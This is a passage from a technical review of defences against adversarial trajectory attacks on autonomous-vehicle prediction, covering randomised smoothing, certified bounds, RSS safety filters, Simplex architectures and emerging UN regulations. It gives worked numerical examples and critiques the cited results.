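A detector can also monitor the forecasts instead of the trajectories. The one in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) adds up evidence over time that forecast errors have become larger than normal, much as LD³ does for position errors. Guo and Su found that normal errors fall into a low group and a high group, with the high group making up between 6 and 42 per cent depending on the model and dataset. Their detector estimates which group the current error belongs to and adjusts its threshold to avoid constant alarms at a busy junction without missing a real change on a quiet motorway. It can measure an error only after the other vehicle has moved, so it is better suited to detecting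 a sustained attack than a single bad forecast.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An attack designed for an undefended predictor may fail against a defended one because nobody adapted it. An attacker who knows that the car checks for varying acceleration can limit that variation when searching for an adversarial path. The smooth paths that Yin and colleagues produce may get past the 2022 rule without adaptation.

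A defence can also pass a test without removing the weakness. If the defence makes the gradient noisy, projected gradient descent may fail to find an attack that a gradient-free search still finds. A convincing test therefore runs several kinds of search, each against the complete defended system.

The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) recommends more research on black-box attacks because outsiders can't inspect most driving systems. That is sensible for estimating how likely an attack is, but tests of a defence should still assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Even these tests cover only the attacks that their designers thought of, so some researchers have looked for a mathematical guarantee.

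### Randomised smoothing

Trajectory smoothing straightens a single input. Randomised smoothing instead makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, runs the predictor on every copy and averages the forecasts. It can work on an existing model without retraining.

The noise limits what an attacker can achieve with a small, precise shift. If the noise typically moves each position by half a metre and the attacker shifts one position by ten centimetres, the noisy copies of the original and shifted trajectories look much alike, so their average forecasts must also be similar.

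Schumann and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with 20 copies per forecast. They added noise either to the positions or to the acceleration and steering that produced them. The table shows the setting that worked most consistently for each predictor, with no retraining of the predictors. The attacks could shift the path by up to one metre.

| Predictor and dataset | Normal ADE, without and with smoothing | ADE under attack, without and with smoothing |
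|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.47 m, 0.47 m | 2.06 m, 2.02 m |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.17 m, 1.16 m | 2.95 m, 1.43 m |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.12 m, 0.34 m | 6.34 m, 2.71 m |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.54 m, 0.49 m | 0.75 m, 0.57 m |

Smoothing almost tripled the normal error of Trajectron++ on rounD, although the paper concludes that it reduces normal accuracy at most marginally. Training that model with noise in the acceleration and steering reduced its error under attack further, to 1.10 metres, with a normal error of 0.38 metres. Poorly chosen noise can make predictions much worse. One-metre noise in the positions raised ADAPT's normal error on L-GAP from 1.17 to 6.58 metres.

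These gains are empirical and were measured against one kind of attack. The paper leaves guarantees to future work and doesn't report recomputing the attacks against the smoothed models, so an attacker who knows about the smoothing might do better.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, derive a guarantee for pedestrian forecasts. They choose an error limit, such as an ADE of two metres, and measure how often the forecasts from noisy copies stay within it. The certified distance is:

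R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is a cautious estimate of the share of noisy copies whose forecasts stay within the error limit. The function Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for 50 per cent, 1.28 for 90 per cent and 2.33 for 99 per cent. If σ is 0.3 metres and p is 99 per cent, R is 0.70 metres. No input change smaller than R can push the share below half. More noise increases R only if the forecasts remain accurate enough to keep p high.

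*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates an area that the forecast can't leave. The method adds random noise to the input 100 times and takes the median of the resulting forecasts, which a few extreme ones hardly affect. With noise of 0.2 metres, an input change of up to 0.1 metres can move the median no further than the 31st or 69th percentile of the noisy forecasts for the unchanged input. For the predictor EqMotion, this smoothing raised the normal final displacement error (FDE) only from 1.12 to 1.14 metres, and the guaranteed worst case averaged 2.07 metres. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second on one graphics card.

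Averaging forecasts causes problems when another driver has two distinct options. If half the forecasts have an oncoming car turning across the junction and half have it waiting, the average puts it partway through the turn, where it is unlikely to stop. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the forecasts into groups, discards outliers and averages within each group, so the planner receives both options with their probabilities. On driving-simulator data, this method's distribution was on average 27 per cent closer to the true one than the earlier method's. It still guarantees a minimum probability that the forecast stays within certain areas.

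### Whether the certified distances are large enough

Zhang and colleagues report certified distances of 0.17 to 0.73 metres in the TrajRS test that covers every forecast a model might make. Each distance applies to the combined shift across all eight observed positions, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. If an attacker shifts all eight equally, 0.73 metres allows 0.73 / √8 ≈ 0.26 metres per position, and 0.17 metres allows about 0.06 metres. Bahari and colleagues use 0.1 metres across nine positions, or about 0.03 metres each.

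*DTP-Attack* changed vehicle positions by 0.12 to 0.45 metres on average. Over eight positions, that gives a Euclidean norm of at least 0.34 to 1.27 metres. The best TrajRS result would cover the smaller of these changes, but not one-metre shifts, which have a norm of 2.8 metres. It would easily cover ordinary tracking errors of a few centimetres, so the guarantees may be more useful against sensor noise than against a determined attacker.

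The permitted forecast errors are a bigger problem. The TrajRS distances apply to error limits of two to five metres. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 6.7 metres in the 4.8 seconds of the forecast. If the model wrongly predicts that she will stand still, the average displacement error is about 3.6 metres, which counts as safe under a four-metre limit. A forecast that has her walking at half her real speed would count as safe even under a two-metre limit, and two of the four models received no certificate at that limit.

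The results also come from a single pedestrian's trajectory in that dataset. The method measures error against the path the pedestrian actually took, so a developer can use it to compare models on recordings, but a car can't calculate the certificate while driving.

### Why a bounded forecast can still lead to an unsafe plan

A guarantee limits how far an attacker can move the forecast, but it doesn't make the original forecast right. If a predictor made the same mistake as Uber's software and forecast that a crossing pedestrian would stand still for every noisy copy of the input, its forecast would be stable but wrong.

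The bound can also be wider than the room available. A car passing a cyclist with 0.4 metres to spare could still hit the cyclist if the forecast is guaranteed only to within a metre. In tests by Bahari and colleagues, the forecast path conflicted with a neighbouring pedestrian in 9 to 11 per cent of cases, but the figure rose to between 49 and 57 per cent when they counted every position within the bounds. A planner that avoided all those positions might have nowhere to go, and would often stop unnecessarily. If it used only the middle of each bound, it would ignore other positions to which an attacker could still move the forecast.

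## Checking the plan before the car follows it

A guarantee on the forecast can be too loose to keep a car safe, so engineers also check the plan itself. A safety filter is separate, simpler software that tests each planned trajectory before the controller receives it. If the trajectory fails, the filter substitutes a fallback such as braking. The planners in the DERAIL experiments chose the highest-scoring candidate trajectory without such a check.

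The filter has to be simple because engineers can analyse a small program completely but can only sample the behaviour of a large neural network. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) calculate that a company would have to sample about 30 billion miles of driving to show that its cars cause fewer than one fatal accident in a billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

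### The steps of a check

The filter repeats these steps in every planning cycle:

1. It predicts where the car will be if it follows the plan for a short time.
2. It tests the result against fixed limits, such as a minimum gap or the edge of the road.
3. If the plan passes, the controller receives it unchanged.
4. If the plan fails, the filter asks the planner for a new one or applies the fallback.
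5. Once the planner's proposals pass again, normal driving resumes.

A plan should pass only if the fallback would still work afterwards. In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary van 25 metres ahead, and braking to a stop at 6 m/s² takes 18.75 metres. Suppose the forecast wrongly shows the van pulling away, so the planner keeps proposing to drive on. The filter ignores the forecast and treats the van as stationary. It checks ten plans a second, so each accepted plan takes the car 1.5 metres closer. After four accepted plans, 19 metres remain. A fifth would leave 17.5 metres, less than the car needs to stop, so the filter rejects it and brakes, and the car stops 0.25 metres short of the van.

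### A safe following distance

A moving car ahead needs a different limit, because it will also travel some distance while braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, provide one in responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of rules for careful driving. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is:

d = v₁ × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v₁ + a × ρ)² / (2 × b₁) − v₂² / (2 × b₂)

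The symbols mean:

- d: the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car, taken as zero if the formula gives a negative number
- v₁ and v₂: the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ: the rear car's response time
- a: the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b₁: the least braking the rear car will then apply
- b₂: the hardest braking expected of the front car

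Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s when the front car brakes at 8 m/s² (b₂). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² (a) during its response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² (b₁). It covers 7.75 metres while responding and 32 metres while braking from 16 m/s. The front car covers 14.06 metres before it stops. The safe gap is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.06 ≈ 25.7 metres.

When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must, after the response time, brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe or the car has stopped. Suppose another car cuts in 10 metres ahead, also at 15 m/s, and keeps that speed. The ego vehicle holds its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s². After 0.9 seconds of braking, it has slowed to 11.4 m/s and the gap has grown to 11.6 metres. The safe gap at that speed is 11.1 metres, so normal driving can resume.

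Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts with a safe gap and always responds this way will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b₂. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of moving systems, to confirm that no collisions occur. Raising b₂ from 8 to 10 m/s², to allow for a front car that can brake harder, increases the safe gap in the example to 28.5 metres.

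### What worst-case assumptions cost

The formula uses only the current gap, the two speeds and the assumed limits, not the forecast, so an attacker can't shrink the required gap by making the forecast show a car pulling away. But this protects against only one kind of error. If an adversarial trajectory makes the planner brake for a lane change that never happens, the plan still passes the check because braking satisfies the rule.

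Safer assumptions also reduce the number of cars a road can carry. If the filter assumed that the front car could stop instantly, the safe gap in the example would be 39.75 metres. With cars five metres long, a lane moving at 15 m/s could then carry about 1,200 cars an hour, compared with 1,760 at the 25.7-metre gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the limits, because the limits determine what a driver may reasonably expect of others.

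### Exchanging information with the planner

A filter that can only stop the car will often stop it unnecessarily. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these stops in *Synergistic Simplex*. They build on Perception Simplex, in which a lidar program without neural networks looks for obstacles that the learned system has missed. Geometry guarantees that the program detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. This guarantee sets a maximum speed from which the car can always stop. But the program can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so the car may brake for one beside its path.

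In the new design, the safety layer sends the planner the limits that a rejected plan broke, and brakes only if the next plan also fails. The learned layer also sends lane boundaries to the safety layer, which then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for those in the next lane.

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in CARLA by making a learned planner, TransFuser++, miss a stationary obstacle. Each design had ten runs with the obstacle in each position:

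| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

TransFuser++ can't accept limits from outside, so replanning was tested separately in another simulator, where the car got past an obstacle in its lane and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. No experiment has combined the two links.

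The safety guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. It covers only faults in obstacle detection, so the lane boundaries must also be correct. The paper argues that relying on them adds no new kind of failure, because a car with wrong lane boundaries is unsafe anyway. But its own formulas show that when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together, an unsafe result is more likely than with Perception Simplex. If each fault has an even chance of affecting the next stage, the probability of an unsafe result is 50 per cent with Perception Simplex, 62.5 per cent with Synergistic Simplex and 75 per cent with no safety layer. Such double failures may rarely happen by accident, but an attacker could try to cause one. In TransFuser++, a single network detects both lanes and obstacles, so one misleading input might corrupt both outputs.

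### Rejecting commands that spoil the trip

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* uses a monitor to catch commands that are safe for the moment but would make the trip fail. For each command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead and tests whether the car would stay safe and whether it could still reach its required checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish with its remaining fuel. If a command fails either test, the car keeps to its lane and slows down.

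In 108 simulated trips with faulty commands, the monitor raised the success rate from 44 to 73 per cent. A filter that checked only immediate safety left it at 44 per cent and detected none of the trip-level faults. Predicting one or two steps ahead gave success rates of 52 and 54 per cent, while four steps gave 72 per cent. The monitor also rejected 8 per cent of good commands with four steps, 11 per cent with six and 2 per cent with eight. This uneven pattern suggests that this test was too small to give reliable rates.

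The weak point was the fallback, which activated in all 30 failed trips but didn't prevent the failures. In 24 of them, the car also failed to stay safe from immediate hazards such as other vehicles. The monitor also needs the restricted areas on its map, so it would not have helped the Waymo cars that entered construction zones after failing to recognise the closures.

### Recovery manoeuvres that must pass the same check

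*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives the car more options than slowing down. A separate detection module describes the scene, and a rule-based verifier scores each planned trajectory for collisions, road edges, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. If no plan passes, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre such as creeping forward, steering around an obstacle or reversing. The system uses ordinary geometry to turn that choice into a trajectory, which must pass the same verifier. If the verifier rejects it, the model can adjust the manoeuvre or choose another.

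The researchers added these parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a learned planner, and tested the combinations on Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with many unusual situations:

| System | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the separate detection module as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

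The verifier prevented most collisions but slightly reduced the number of successful routes, because the car often stopped and did not start again. Recovery manoeuvres got the car moving again but almost tripled the collision rate. Choosing manoeuvres at random resulted in 73.0 per cent of routes being successful and 0.210 collisions per route, which was worse than braking alone.

In a separate comparison, adding RSS braking to the same planner lowered the success rate from 63.8 to 55.6 per cent, while AutoAgent0 raised it to 83.8 per cent. The researchers used their own adaptation of RSS and ran each route once, so the result is better evidence of the drawbacks of having braking as the only fallback than of how RSS performs in general.

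Much of AutoAgent0's benefit comes from better information. SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, but the detection module also uses lidar and comes from another driving system, BridgeDrive. When BridgeDrive did the driving, AutoAgent0 raised the success rate only from 85.0 to 90.3 per cent. BridgeDrive alone did slightly better overall than SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0, but worse on the unusual routes (75.0 per cent compared with 81.0).

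Choosing a recovery manoeuvre takes seconds. At 15 m/s the car would travel 15 metres or more in that time, so this kind of recovery suits a car that has already slowed down or stopped.

### How a safety filter can fail

A filter may approve a dangerous plan if it receives false data, even if its formula is correct. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s, but an attack on the sensors makes it appear to travel at 15 m/s. The filter would accept a gap of 25.7 metres, although the safe gap is 33.5 metres.

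The usual solution is to give the filter its own sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to detect every object. If each made a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 31,600, both would do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. This estimate applies to accidental, unrelated errors. Independence also makes attacks harder, but the estimate doesn't cover them because an attacker can try to deceive both subsystems at once. A lidar check should still work well against an adversarial patch that affects only cameras. It would help less against the objects that Lou and colleagues placed beside a parked car, which misled lidar detection in their experiments.

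Emergency braking can also cause a crash. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle braked at 6 m/s² and was hit by a car following 15 metres behind. That car would have had room to stop if the ego vehicle had braked at 4 m/s², the minimum in the RSS example. Keeping a longer gap in front also protects the car behind, because the ego vehicle can brake more gently. This doesn't help when an obstacle appears at close range, or when the ego vehicle comes to rest in a motorway lane.

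An attacker may want to trigger the fallback. PlanFuzz used a few roadside boxes to do this to a planner, and a cautious filter could have similar weaknesses. Under RSS, anyone can slow the car by cutting in front of it. A graduated response limits the harm. In the cut-in example, the ego vehicle slowed by 3.6 m/s and drove on, whereas a filter that could only order a full stop would have blocked the lane. More complex fallbacks have their own risks, as AutoAgent0's collision rate shows.

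Remote operators can help a car that has stopped and can't find a way to continue. They can't react in the last fraction of a second before a collision, and they can make things worse, as Waymo's operators did for a car stuck among traffic cones. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that fewer human interventions may reduce costs, but withholding necessary help can undermine safety. If an attack or a software fault stopped many cars at once, a small team of operators could not help them all quickly.

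### What the rules require manufacturers to show

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and show that they have put protections in place and tested them. The threats it lists include false V2X and satellite-positioning messages. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by a system's inadequate design or performance when nothing has broken, but it excludes cyberattacks. Neither document clearly covers adversarial trajectories, because the attacker deliberately exploits inadequate performance without tampering with the car.

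The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles require documents showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable safety risk to occupants or other road users. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved rules with a similar aim. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers will need an audited safety management system and credible tests, and will have to monitor how their cars perform on the road and record safety data. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

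UN Regulation 185, one part of this package, is still a draft. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

The package also includes a global technical regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), it requires tests in simulation, on tracks and in the real world, and a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system can drive safely. An amendment proposed in June, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, covers how manufacturers describe the system's response to failures, including fallbacks, redundancy and the use of different kinds of system.

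The draft reporting rules may not cover some dangerous fallbacks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the engineering standards body SAE noted in April 2026 that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a fallback in which the car stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic while stopping.
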